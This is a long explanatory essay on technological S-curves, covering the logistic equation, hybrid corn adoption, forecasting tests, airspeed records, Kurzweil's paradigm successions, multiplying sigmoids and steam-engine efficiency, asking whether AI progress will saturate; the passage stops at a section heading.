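# Technological S-curves and whether AI can escape saturation

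## What is a technological S-curve?

A technological S-curve describes a technology that spreads or improves slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off near a limit. Plotted over time, this growth looks like a stretched letter S, which mathematicians call a sigmoid. Economists and sociologists began using the curve in the mid-twentieth century to describe how people adopt new things, and business writers later applied it to how machines improve. It is now commonly used to argue that artificial intelligence (AI) will level off because earlier technologies did. This argument often conflates three claims, that growth slows, that growth stops at a ceiling, and that one technology ends while another takes over. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Growth can keep slowing for a very long time without reaching a ceiling, and a technology can reach its ceiling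 while a successor goes on to do the same job better.

Hybrid corn shows the pattern. Breeders make it by crossing genetically different lines of corn, and in the 1930s it began to reach American farmers in large quantities, with yields some 15 to 20 percent above those of ordinary corn. Farmers were still doubtful, and economist Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (1960) notes that almost none planted their whole acreage with it on the first try. Adoption then sped up. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, hybrid seed had spread to all of Iowa's corn land by 1942, about 13 years after it first went on sale. Growth there stopped because Iowa had no more corn land to convert.

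### The logistic equation

An S-curve begins as something very close to exponential growth. A quantity grows exponentially when its speed of growth is proportional to its size:

dA/dt = kA

A is the amount at time t, dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, and k is the growth rate. Money at compound interest behaves like this, and so do bacteria in fresh broth. The doubling time never changes. With k = 0.7 a year, A doubles roughly every twelve months, whether it stands at 1 or at a million. (Growth at that rate compounds continuously, so a year multiplies A by 2.01 and not by 1.7.)

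Bacteria run out of broth, though, and in 1838 the Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst, who was working on human populations, amended the equation to include a maximum. Bacaër (2011), in *Verhulst and the logistic equation (1838)*, recounts that Verhulst estimated the unknown parameters from the figures of several countries, Belgium in particular, and that other researchers rediscovered the work only in the 1920s. The amended version, the logistic equation, takes the exponential speed and multiplies it by the fraction of room still empty:

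dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling, which A approaches but does not pass. A/K is the fraction of the ceiling already reached, so 1 − A/K is the fraction remaining. The constant k is still a growth rate, but A now grows at roughly that rate only at the start, when it is far below K.

Suppose K is 1,000. When A is 1, the bracket equals 0.999 and growth is almost exponential. When A is 100, the bracket is 0.9, and when A is 990, it is 0.01, so growth has nearly stopped even though A is large. This slowing near the ceiling is called saturation. For a new product, the bracket is the share of potential users who haven't yet adopted it. Growth slows because existing users spread the product to non-users, who become scarce as adoption rises.

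Growth is fastest when A is half of K. The right-hand side multiplies out to kA − kA²/K, and a graph of that speed against A is a symmetrical arch that starts at zero when A is zero and returns to zero when A equals K, so its top lies at K/2. This is the inflection point. The percentage growth rate, k(1 − A/K), falls from the start and has dropped to half of k by the inflection point. Two people can therefore look at the same record and disagree about whether growth is speeding up, because one is counting absolute gains and the other percentages. The logistic curve has its inflection point halfway up because it is symmetrical, but not every sigmoid is. The Gompertz curve, a common lopsided one, has its inflection point at about 37 percent of the ceiling.

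How long does it take to get to the midpoint? The easiest route is through the ratio of full room to empty room, A/(K − A). Under logistic growth that ratio rises exponentially at the rate k from beginning to end, even while A itself flattens out. At the midpoint the ratio is 1. The time to the midpoint is therefore the time that the ratio needs to climb from its starting value to 1:

t = ln((K − A₀)/A₀) / k

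where A₀ is the starting amount and ln is the natural logarithm.

If k = 0.7 a year and A starts at 1, then with K = 1,000 the ratio starts at 1/999 and has to grow 999-fold to reach the midpoint, which takes 6.91/0.7, or about 9.9 years. With K = 10,000 it has to grow 9,999-fold, which takes 9.21/0.7, or about 13.2 years. Raising the ceiling tenfold delays the midpoint by only 3.3 years, and each further tenfold rise adds another 3.3 years, the time A takes to multiply by ten while its growth is nearly exponential.

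A forecaster who is wrong about K by a factor of ten can still predict when growth will slow to within a few years, but will be wrong by the same factor about how far the technology will go. Early data do little to help. After five years, A is 32.1 under the lower ceiling and 33.0 under the higher one, a gap smaller than ordinary measurement error. After some 15,000 to 20,000 S-curve fits, Modis (2007) warned in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* that fitting programs tend to place the ceiling too low.

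### Three graphs that share a name

People use the term S-curve for at least three different graphs: the share of people who use a technology over time, the technology's performance over time, and its performance against the research effort behind it.

The S-curve model is best supported for adoption. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in each American state and crop-reporting district, summarizing each area's data in three numbers: when adoption began, how fast it rose and where it levelled off. The areas differed widely on all three. Parts of Iowa had a tenth of their corn acreage under hybrid seed in 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that level only after 1948, partly because breeders had to develop suitable strains for each locality and good ones for the South appeared only in the mid-1940s. Adoption was faster where hybrids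 were more profitable. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by about the same percentage everywhere, so the gain in bushels was largest where yields were already high, and farmers there switched fastest.

The ceilings varied too. By 1959 most of the Corn Belt was close to 100 percent. The South was heading for about 70 to 80 percent, and the western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas had settled at roughly 30 to 60 percent, because hybrid seed was profitable there only on the better or irrigated land. A fixed ceiling, K in the equation, fitted the data well in most areas, but Griliches did not treat it as permanent, because K depends on current conditions and would change with better hybrids or a better market for corn.

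In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, the sociologist Everett Rogers (2003) extended the pattern well beyond farming. In his explanation, a few people adopt at first, more adopt in each succeeding period, and the curve eventually flattens because few people remain who have not adopted. He wrote that most innovations follow this course, though some take off very late and some hardly at all. In the Peruvian village of Los Molinas, local custom held that only sick people should drink boiled water. A health worker spent two years urging about two hundred families to boil their drinking water and persuaded eleven, and adoption stopped at about 5 percent.

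A performance curve plots a measure such as the speed of an aircraft or the fuel efficiency of an engine over time. An adoption curve has a limit known in advance, since no more than 100 percent of farmers can plant a seed. The ceiling on performance, if there is one, comes from physics or from the limits of a particular design, and engineers usually have to discover it. There is also less reason to expect performance to follow a logistic curve. Modis holds that logistic growth requires something that can multiply and a limited niche for it to fill. Adoption qualifies because users recruit other users. It is much less obvious what multiplies when an engine becomes more efficient, so the case for an S-curve has to rest on how well the curve fits the data, and the fit varies from one technology to another.

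In *Innovation*, the management consultant Richard Foster (1986) put research effort, such as money or engineers' hours, on the horizontal axis instead of time. Early effort brings little because researchers are still learning what works. Then results come quickly, until the approach nears its limits and each further dollar yields less.

Performance can follow a very different curve when plotted against effort instead of time. Suppose that each doubling of cumulative research spending adds one unit of performance, and that cumulative spending doubles every year. Plotted against time, performance rises in a straight line, by one unit a year. Plotted against cumulative spending, it flattens, because the tenth unit costs 512 times as much as the first. Returns are diminishing, meaning that each further unit of effort yields less, but there is no ceiling, because enough doublings would raise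 performance to any level. If spending stops doubling every year, the graph against time flattens too, and an observer who has only that graph may attribute the slowdown to the technology rather than to the change in spending.

Whether a technology has leveled off depends on what is being graphed, because performance and adoption can saturate at different times. In 1601, according to Rogers, the English captain James Lancaster gave three teaspoonfuls of lemon juice a day to the sailors on one of four ships bound for India. They stayed healthy, while 110 of the 278 men on the other ships had died of scurvy by the halfway point. The remedy already worked about as well as it ever would, but the British Navy didn't adopt citrus juice until 1795, and the merchant fleet didn't until 1865. Adoption can also level off first. Iowa had no farmers left to adopt hybrid corn after 1942, yet corn yields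 kept rising for decades as breeders released better hybrids and farmers applied more fertilizer.

### Linear, exponential, logistic and hyperbolic growth

The table shows four quantities that all start at 1. The linear one grows by 0.7 every year. The exponential and logistic ones have k = 0.7, and the logistic one has a ceiling of 1,000. The hyperbolic one equals 12/(12 − t), where t is the year.

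| Year | Linear | Exponential | Logistic | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 8.2 | 8.1 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 5.2 | 67 | 63 | 2 |
| 9 | 7.3 | 545 | 353 | 4 |
| 11 | 8.7 | 2,208 | 689 | 12 |
| 12 | 9.4 | 4,447 | 817 | infinite |
| 15 | 11.5 | 36,316 | 973 | no value |
| 20 | 15 | 1,202,604 | 999 | no value |

The exponential and logistic columns are hard to tell apart for the first six years but differ widely by year 15. The hyperbolic column is still the smallest of the four at year 9, and three years later it is infinite. Its first doubling takes six years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within twelve years.

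Hyperbolic growth follows the equation dA/dt = cA², where c is a constant (1/12 in the table). Dividing both sides by A gives a percentage growth rate of cA, which rises as A rises. Growth is superexponential if its percentage rate increases over time. If it also reaches infinity at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does, it is singular. Not all superexponential growth is singular. For example, a quantity whose growth rate rises by one percentage point every year accelerates forever but is still finite at every date.

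In a famous 1960 paper, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to 24 historical estimates of world population and found that growth had been accelerating. One explanation is a feedback loop in which more people had more ideas, and better techniques then fed more people. *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026) reports that, under the formula, the doubling time would shrink from about 30 years in 1960 to five years by 2016 and six months by late 2025, and the population would become infinite on November 13, 2026. *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026) reports that the exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, and that the paper's margin of error was five and a half years either way. Instead, people had fewer children. World population has passed 8 billion, and many governments now worry about low birth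 rates.

The formula summarized about two thousand years of population estimates, and its projections stayed fairly accurate until about 1993, a third of a century after publication, so its eventual failure doesn't show that accelerating growth is always an illusion. The extrapolation to infinity failed because no physical quantity can reach infinity. Shendruk notes that population growth peaked in the 1960s, just as the paper came out, so the projected totals kept looking right for decades after the acceleration had ended.

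### What grows in AI

In AI, several quantities grow at once. They include computing power, the amount of calculation developers use to train and run a model, and algorithmic efficiency, which rises when researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less calculation. Effective compute is the product of the two. A developer who uses four times as much computing power as the year before, with algorithms that need only a third as much for the same result, has twelve times the effective compute. Effective compute measures what goes into a model, not how much ability each doubling adds. Since 2024, developers have also put computing power into reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and the training program adjusts it to make the kinds of attempt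 that earned a reward, for instance for a correct answer, more likely. A reasoning model can also work longer on a harder question, so extra computing power can improve its answers after training. Each of these quantities has its own curve, so if the supply of chips stopped growing, better algorithms could still raise effective compute.

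## Do technologies follow S-curves, and what happens when one ends?

Technologies seldom improve along a single smooth S-curve. In *Technological Evolution and Radical Innovation* (2005), the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies in four markets and found that performance usually stayed flat for a long period, jumped, and then went flat again. Anyone who mistook an early plateau for the technology's limit would have given up on it too soon.

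### Testing the curves against real records

*Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step and Wait and compared it with eight others on 25 technologies from six markets: lighting, computer memory, monitors, printers, data transfer and car batteries. For each technology, the team recorded the performance of the best product on sale each year, using one measure that mattered to buyers, such as lumens per watt for lamps or pixels per square inch for monitors. This produced 804 yearly records across all the technologies.

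The team held back the last five years of each record, 2005 to 2009, fitted the models to the earlier years and compared their forecasts with what happened. One rival model was an exponential curve, the shape of Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The logistic, Gompertz and Bass models were S-curves, and marketers use the Bass model for products that spread by word of mouth. The Gupta and Tobit II models allow irregular jumps. The team also tried a linear regression and a forecast of no change, which repeats the last known value for five years.

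Step and Wait predicts the size of a technology's next improvement and the time until it arrives. Both predictions combine the technology's own history with the histories of other technologies. The forecast for a brand-new technology is based entirely on the others, and the technology's own history counts for more as it grows longer.

The table gives the median error across the 25 technologies. The right-hand column is for models that also used background facts, such as the year a technology came out and how many rivals it had.

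| Model | Error from past performance alone | Error with background facts |
|---|---|---|
| Step and Wait | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| No change | 0.24 | – |
| Gupta | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Logistic | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Bass | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| Gompertz | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Tobit II | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Exponential | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Linear regression | – | 0.55 |

These errors are in natural logarithms, so 0.27 means that a forecast was typically off by a factor of about 1.31, and 0.45 means a factor of about 1.57. Using past performance alone, all three S-curves were more accurate than the exponential curve but less accurate than a forecast of no change. Adding background facts made the exponential curve more accurate and the S-curves less accurate, but Step and Wait was still the only model that beat the no-change forecast. Its lead depends partly on how error is measured. When the team measured each error as a percentage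 of the level reached, Step and Wait with background facts only tied with the exponential, logistic and Gompertz models, at 7 percent.

No shape suited every technology. Step and Wait had or tied for the lowest error on 10 of the 25 technologies, and the logistic curve did on 5. The logistic curve predicted the resolution of cathode-ray monitors, the bulky glass screens that preceded flat panels, to within about 1 percent. Every model's predictions for light-emitting diodes (LEDs) were off by an average factor of three or more.

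The technologies also improved at very different rates. Sood and colleagues report that incandescent bulbs typically went nearly 20 years between improvements, for a gain of about 12 percent. Magnetic storage gained about 42 percent every 15 months. It took 28 months to double, compared with 13 months under Kryder's law, the hard-drive industry's version of Moore's law.

The staircase comes partly from how the team measured performance. The best product on sale improves only when a firm releases a better one, so the record has to move in steps, but those steps can still follow an S-curve overall. The five-year test is also short. A forecast of no change does well over five years if many technologies are between steps, but it would be useless over fifty. Three of the 25 technologies came out in 2002 or later, which left at most three years of data to fit.

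The sample covers only six markets and leaves out what the products cost and how much was spent on research. Without the research spending, the data can't show whether a flat stretch came from a physical limit or from firms putting their money elsewhere. The results are good evidence against using a fitted S-curve to predict the next few years of a technology's performance, but they provide little evidence about whether a ceiling exists.

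### When one technology replaces another

A technology that nears its limit can give way to another that does the same job but has a different limit. The lead can change hands more than once. Liquid-crystal monitors overtook cathode-ray monitors in resolution in 1996. Sony then introduced a flat-screen cathode-ray tube, and the older technology regained the lead for a few years before losing it for good in 2001. *Demystifying Disruption* (Sood and Tellis, 2010) reports that gas-discharge lighting stagnated and then regained the lead after almost 20 years.

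Airspeed is a cleaner case, because record-keepers have followed one number through several kinds of engine.

| Date | Aircraft | Engine | Speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 1927 | Macchi M.52 | Piston | 479 |
| October 1934 | Macchi M.C.72 | Piston | 709 |
| April 1939 | Messerschmitt Me 209 | Piston | 755 |
| November 1945 | Gloster Meteor | Jet | 976 |
| October 1967 | X-15A-2 | Rocket | 7,274 |
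| July 1976 | SR-71 Blackbird | Jet | 3,530 |

The first two speeds come from a list by the Speed Record Club. The record for propeller aircraft rose by about 33 km/h a year between 1927 and 1934, but by only about 10 km/h a year between 1934 and 1939. One reason for the slowdown is that a propeller loses efficiency as its blade tips approach the speed of sound. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI) certifies flying records and keeps a page for each one. FAI's *Fritz Wendel (GER)* gives 755.14 km/h for the Messerschmitt, the last piston-engined aircraft to hold the absolute record. FAI's *H.J. Wilson (GBR)* gives 975.68 km/h for the Meteor, the first jet to hold it. Both pilots flew a 3-kilometer course, and the jet was 29 percent faster.

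A jet engine has no propeller, so it escaped the propeller's limit. Over the next three decades, jets reached 3.6 times the Meteor's speed. FAI's *Eldon W. Joersz (USA)* lists the record as 3,529.56 km/h, set by the SR-71, an American reconnaissance aircraft, on July 28, 1976. The record still stood when FAI published *Eldon Joersz* (2016) for its fortieth anniversary, and it has now lasted half a century.

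Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog post about forecasts that AI will level off, describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, each of which improved until it hit its limits and a better one replaced it. On this account the last generation reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, and the economic and regulatory will to develop anything faster was missing. (The post calls this last generation ramjets, but FAI classes the SR-71 as a turbojet.)

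The X-15 supports the economic half of that explanation. It was an experimental rocket plane, released in midair from a bomber, and it flew at more than twice the SR-71's speed nine years before the SR-71 set its record. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 3, 1967* calls this the highest speed any crewed airplane has reached. People could therefore fly much faster than 3,530 km/h, but heat made it difficult. Even with a protective coating designed to burn away, the X-15 suffered so much heat damage that a dummy engine fell off in flight. A rocket also has to carry its own oxygen, and few customers wanted to pay for that. Even the SR-71 was a specialized plane, and Lockheed built only 32 of them.

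Gains in propeller aircraft speed slowed in the 1930s, jets took over in the 1940s, and no successor to jets came after 1976. A forecaster in 1939 could have correctly predicted that propeller aircraft would soon level off, but would have been badly wrong to conclude that airspeed would too. A forecaster in 1976 who expected another engine to continue the trend, as jets had done, would also have been wrong.

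### Can successions go on forever?

Computing hardware has had a longer run. *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, by the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), plots the computing speed that $1,000 would buy in 49 famous calculators and computers of the twentieth century. By Kurzweil's figures, this speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. This superexponential growth continued through the five kinds of hardware listed in *The future of accelerating intelligence* (Kurzweil, 2002), which are electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could shrink them no further, according to Kurzweil's remarks on the website Edge, and transistors then continued the trend.

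Kurzweil draws a general law from this. A method of solving a problem improves exponentially until it has exhausted its potential, and then a fundamentally different method takes over, so exponential growth continues even though each method levels off. Two feedback loops are supposed to sustain this growth. Engineers use the tools from one stage to build the next, and people put more resources into a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. Kurzweil accepted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest, because transistors would by then be only a few atoms wide, but expected computing to keep growing, next through chips built in three dimensions.

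The distinction between a method and the job it does is sound, and the airspeed record before 1976 supports it. The argument that the pattern is a law is much weaker. Kurzweil chose computing, where successors kept arriving, and chose famous machines, many of which are famous because they were unusually good for their time. The resources loop also makes the trend depend on continued spending, and the research effort behind each doubling in Moore's law has risen steeply. Airspeed had both feedback loops for decades. Engineers used what they learned from each aircraft to design the next, and governments paid for faster ones, but this did not produce a successor to the SR-71.

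Data on the 25 technologies offer some support for Kurzweil. Sood and colleagues found that technologies introduced more recently tended to improve faster, with a correlation of more than 0.6 between the date of introduction and the logarithm of the growth rate. But many of the older technologies in the sample are lamps and batteries, and many of the newer ones are digital, so the correlation partly compares different industries. The trend holds fairly well within lighting, where LEDs improved by about 9 percent a year and incandescent bulbs by 1 percent, according to the Step and Wait estimates. It doesn't hold within batteries, where the flow cell, introduced in 1980, improved more slowly than the galvanic cell, introduced in 1780.

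The economist Giovanni Dosi had offered a more modest account of the same pattern in *Technological paradigms and technological trajectories* (1982). He borrowed the word paradigm from Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, who used it for the framework within which scientists choose their problems. A technological paradigm similarly defines which problems are important for engineers and what kind of solution to look for, so their improvements follow a predictable direction, which Dosi called a trajectory. Makers of magnetic storage, for example, spent some 30 years packing more data into each square inch.

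A shared direction speeds progress but makes a successor easy to miss, because the successor usually solves a different problem. General Motors spent more than a billion dollars on hydrogen fuel cells while lithium-ion batteries were pulling ahead, and launched a lithium-ion car only in December 2010, after Tesla had shown that one could work. Dosi's theory explains why progress comes in separate runs, each with its own limits, but it doesn't predict when the next run will start. Kurzweil proposes a timetable in which the time between paradigms halves every decade, but airspeed is a clear counterexample to any such timetable for technology in general.

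### What happens when S-curves multiply

Some technologies replace earlier ones, as the jet engine replaced the propeller, but many improvements work together and their effects multiply. In Kurzweil's example, engineers in the 1970s doubled the number of transistors on a chip every 24 months. The circuits also ran twice as fast because signals had less distance to travel. Together the two gains quadrupled computing power.

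Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, proved a theorem about what happens when every such component follows its own S-curve. They devised it for an argument that recent progress in AI combines two components, base models and reasoning, but the mathematics applies to any technology with parts that multiply. Let σ be a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1:

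σ(x) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ)

It reaches its midpoint, one half, when x = 0. Now take k of these curves, space their midpoints evenly at a distance α, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and f is the performance of the whole technology. The theorem requires α to be at least 2, so that the midpoints aren't too close together.

The easiest way to see what f does is to look at its percentage growth rate. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add: if one part improves by 3 percent and another by 2 percent, the product improves by about 5 percent. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 1 has a percentage growth rate of 1 − σ in these units of time. The growth rate of f is therefore

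[1 − σ(x − α)] + [1 − σ(x − 2α)] + … + [1 − σ(x − kα)]

Each bracket is close to 1 until its component nears its midpoint, and close to 0 once the component is well past it. The sum is roughly the number of components that have not yet saturated.

The theorem describes the three phases that result. Before time zero, all k components are still growing almost exponentially, and f grows like eᵏˣ. Between time zero and the last midpoint, f is roughly

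exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²)

The growth rate is the slope of that exponent, k − x/α, which falls by one each time another midpoint passes. After the last midpoint, f lies between one quarter and 1, so the technology can improve at most fourfold from there. Ge and colleagues call the middle phase squared exponential growth, but percentage growth slows during this phase because the formula traces the rising side of a bell curve.

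The proof splits the components into those past their midpoints and those still short of them. The product of those past their midpoints is at least one quarter, however many there are, because the midpoints are spaced far enough apart that all but the latest few components are extremely close to their ceilings. Each component still short of its midpoint behaves almost like a pure exponential. One that is two midpoints away is smaller by a factor of about e²ᵅ, one that is three away by about e³ᵅ, and so on. Multiplying these factors adds their exponents, and the sum 1 + 2 + 3 + ... produces the squared term.

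Suppose a technology has four components. Each doubles about once a year while far below its ceiling, and they reach their midpoints in years 5, 10, 15 and 20. The table shows the growth rate of the whole technology at several points in time.

| Year | Sum of the brackets | Growth of the whole at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.97 | 16-fold a year |
| 7.5 | 2.99 | 8-fold a year |
| 12.5 | 2.00 | 4-fold a year |
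| 17.5 | 1.01 | 2-fold a year |
| 22.5 | 0.16 | 11 percent a year |

In year 17.5, the technology is still doubling annually, a rate most industries would consider spectacular, but its growth rate has been falling since the start. Chip progress slowed similarly. Clock speeds largely stopped rising in the mid-2000s while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing, so further growth depended on only one of the two components in Kurzweil's example.

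This all depends on the components multiplying, an assumption that Ge and colleagues list among their limitations because nobody has properly tested it. It clearly fails where one technology replaces another, since a jet's speed doesn't multiply a propeller's. A succession of replacements produces a steady exponential only if each new ceiling exceeds the last by the same ratio at equal intervals. If every successor can do ten times as much as its predecessor and one matures every ten years, performance grows by about 26 percent a year on average.

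The theorem also assumes that all the components exist from the beginning. Even the one with the latest midpoint is already growing exponentially at time zero, which is why the growth rate starts high and steps down. Real components are often invented later, and they contribute no growth until then. Suppose that each new component doubles performance once a year for ten years, and that a new one arrives just as the old one finishes. Performance then doubles every year for as long as new components keep arriving. If they stop, growth ends when the last one saturates, with no earlier sign of this in the performance record.

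If inventions came every five years instead of every ten, two components would be growing at any moment, and performance would quadruple each year. If the gaps between inventions kept shrinking, growth would become superexponential. This arithmetic works for any rate of invention, but it leaves out what causes new inventions.

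## Why did the steam engine level off while industrial growth went on?

The steam engine helped people make further inventions, including better steam engines, but it still leveled off. Its thermal efficiency, the share of the fuel's heat that it turns into work, rose about fiftyfold between 1712 and the early twentieth century. Other machines then replaced steam engines in most uses, but the industrial economies that had grown up around them kept growing.

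### Two centuries of better engines

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built the first successful steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston, a jet of cold water condensed the steam, and the air outside pushed the piston down into the partial vacuum. The cold water also chilled the cylinder at every stroke, so the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Visualizing Energy's *Maximum efficiencies of engines and turbines, 1700-2000* puts the engine's efficiency at 0.5 percent. Coal mines could afford to run it because their fuel was cheap.

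In the early 1770s the engineer John Smeaton built a test engine at his house, varied one part at a time and found the best proportions for Newcomen's design. James Watt changed the design itself. While repairing a model Newcomen engine at the University of Glasgow, Watt realized that the cylinder had to be hot to save fuel and cold to make a good vacuum. In 1765 he solved this by condensing the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder could stay hot.

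Engineers of the time measured an engine's "duty", the number of pounds of water it could lift one foot on a bushel of coal. According to Nuvolari's *The Making of Steam Power Technology* (2004), each million foot-pounds per bushel corresponds to an efficiency of about 0.15 percent with average coal.

| Engine | Duty (millions) | Approximate efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomen engines, average, 1769 | 5.6 | 0.8% |
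| Smeaton's improved version, 1772 | 9.5 | 1.4% |
| Watt, early engines | 18 | 2.7% |
| Watt, mature design | 26 | 3.9% |
| Cornish engines, average, 1838 | 48.7 | below 6.5% |
| Best Cornish engine, 1835 | 91.7 | below 12.3% |

The percentages in the last two rows are upper limits because they don't allow for the high-quality Welsh coal that mines in Cornwall burned. They are already adjusted for the Cornish bushel, which weighed 94 pounds instead of the 84 usual in Newcastle.

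Cornish engineers got these results from high-pressure steam. They let it into the cylinder for as little as the first tenth of the stroke and then closed the valve, and the trapped steam expanded and pushed the piston the rest of the way. Watt had thought of using expansion but feared that high pressure would burst boilers. His patent was also broad enough to block most rivals until it expired in 1800.

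Cornwall had to import its coal by sea, so mine owners there cared more than most about saving fuel. In 1811 they began to publish monthly reports on the design and performance of their engines. Nuvolari argues in *Data for engineering design* that this sharing sped up progress, because engineers could see which designs worked and build on them. They also largely stopped patenting. Cornwall's share of British steam patents fell from 9.4 percent up to 1812 to 0.9 percent in the four decades after, even though Cornish engines were then the best in the country. Rapid improvement lasted from about 1811 to 1846, when the Cornish design reached diminishing returns.

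Compound engines saved more fuel by expanding the steam in stages through two or more cylinders. Steam cools as it expands, so in a single cylinder it chills the metal, which then condenses part of the next charge. Expanding the steam in stages reduces the temperature change in each cylinder. Jonathan Hornblower patented a compound engine in 1781, but compounding saves fuel only at pressures above about 60 pounds per square inch, and the Cornish boiler tended to collapse at around 50. The stronger Lancashire boiler arrived in 1844, and shipbuilders took up compounding in the 1850s.

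Steam engines had reached 25 percent efficiency by the early twentieth century, according to Visualizing Energy, but ordinary engines were well below that. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts (2003) reports in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* that engines burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour before Watt, 12.5 with Watt's design, 5 in the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the early twentieth. Two pounds per horsepower-hour is equivalent to an efficiency of about 13 percent.

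### The Carnot limit

People at the time misjudged how much more the engine could improve. In the late 1790s Watt inspected one of his own firm's engines in Cornwall, which had a duty of 27 million, and called it perfect. Forty years later the best engines had three times that duty. In 1838 the engineer G. H. Palmer calculated that no steam engine could exceed 44 million and concluded that the Cornish figures must be exaggerated, but the best Cornish engines had exceeded that limit since 1825. Palmer had relied on the theory that heat is an indestructible fluid, which physicists abandoned soon afterwards.

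The French engineer Sadi Carnot had found a much better approach in 1824, but it had little influence until William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, took it up in 1848. In its modern form, the Carnot limit is

maximum efficiency = 1 − Tcold/Thot

Thot is the temperature at which the engine takes in heat, and Tcold is the temperature at which it discards the rest. Both are in kelvin, which count from absolute zero, so 0°C is about 273 kelvin. An engine has to discard some heat because it must return to its starting state before repeating the cycle. Its work equals the heat it takes in minus the heat it discards. In an ideal engine, with no friction or leaks, the ratio of discarded heat to incoming heat is Tcold/Thot, and in real engines the ratio is higher.

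An engine that takes in steam at 180°C and releases it at 40°C can have an efficiency of at most 1 − 313/453, or about 31 percent. If the steam enters at 600°C and leaves at 30°C, the limit is 1 − 303/873, or about 65 percent. A better design can exceed these limits only by changing the temperatures.

Watt used steam only slightly hotter than boiling water. If his condenser was at 40°C, the thermodynamic limit on efficiency was about 16 percent, and his engines reached less than a quarter of it. Cornish boilers commonly worked at 40 pounds per square inch, which heated the steam to about 140°C and raised the limit to about 24 percent. The best Cornish engine may have achieved nearly half of that. Engineers were getting closer to the limit while also raising it by making the steam hotter, so the ceiling K in the logistic equation was rising.

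The Carnot limit on efficiency rose slowly because the boiling point of water rises much less than the pressure does. Crafts reports that the highest steam pressure in textile mills rose from 60 pounds per square inch in 1850 to 200 in 1900. That raised the steam's temperature from about 150°C to nearly 200°C and the Carnot limit from about 26 to 34 percent. Engineers could also heat steam further after it left the boiler, but the metal around it had to withstand the heat.

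The steam turbine, which the British engineer Charles Parsons developed in 1884, started a new curve. Steam flows continuously past its blades and spins a shaft, so no cylinder has to heat up and cool down at every stroke. Horseman (2024) reports that turbines eventually replaced piston engines for generating electricity and powering large, fast ships. They also used much hotter steam. According to the encyclopedia article *Turbines, Steam*, the inlet temperature rose an average of 7°C a year during the first half of the twentieth century, and manufacturers had to replace cast iron with cast steel in parts hotter than about 230°C.

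In the early 1920s, power plants still used steam no hotter than 315°C. If the temperature had kept rising by 7°C a year, it would have passed 800°C by the mid-1990s. ABB Review (1996) describes European programs that had developed steels for key components at only up to 600°C. The main obstacle to hotter steam is creep, the slow stretching of hot metal under load. GE's *Supercritical Thinking* describes a plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, that runs on steam at 600°C, and quotes a company engineer who knew of no coal plant with a higher thermal efficiency. Each further degree also adds less to the maximum possible efficiency. Raising the steam from 600°C to 700°C would lift this maximum, the Carnot limit, only from 65 to 69 percent.

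Power stations have since got around this by adding a different machine, the gas turbine. In a combined-cycle plant, the gas turbine burns fuel at temperatures that steam equipment could not withstand, and its exhaust then boils water for a steam turbine. Visualizing Energy puts the efficiency of modern combined-cycle plants at more than 60 percent.

### Feedback among coal, steam and machine tools

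Steam engines helped produce more and better steam engines. They drained the coal mines that supplied their fuel, and railways later carried the coal. The Coalbrookdale ironworks, for decades the leading maker of engine cylinders, probably installed a steam engine in 1742 to pump water back to its waterwheels. Better tools also led to better engines. Watt needed more accurate cylinders than Newcomen had used, and John Wilkinson's boring mill of 1774 could make them. The first full-scale Watt engines followed in 1776.

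This loop did not run away, partly because each round added so little. Suppose that fuel for drainage pumps makes up 10 percent of the price of coal (an invented figure) and that engineers halve the amount of coal the pumps burn. Coal becomes 5 percent cheaper. Because the pumps burn coal, this also lowers the cost of draining the mine, which takes another 0.25 percent off the price. The next round takes off about 0.01 percent, and all the rounds together come to about 5.3 percent. A loop runs away only if each round adds at least as much as the one before, and in this example each round adds only a twentieth as much.

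The rounds also took a long time. Watt needed eleven years to get from the separate condenser to full-scale engines, and textile mills outside Cornwall began to use high-pressure steam only in the 1840s. By Crafts's figures, the yearly cost of one horsepower of steam fell from £33.50 in 1760 to £4 in 1910, in the money of the day, halving about every fifty years. Crafts remarks that steam had no equivalent to Moore's law.

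A steam engine could pump, haul and drive a lathe, but people had to work out how to build a better one, and cheaper coal did not make them think faster. Those who expect a self-improvement loop in AI see this as the difference between AI and steam. Even a much stronger loop in steam would have run into the Carnot limit, which caps the share of heat that an engine can turn into work. The loop could have produced more engines and cheaper ones, but not engines that exceeded this limit.

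### How much steam added to British growth

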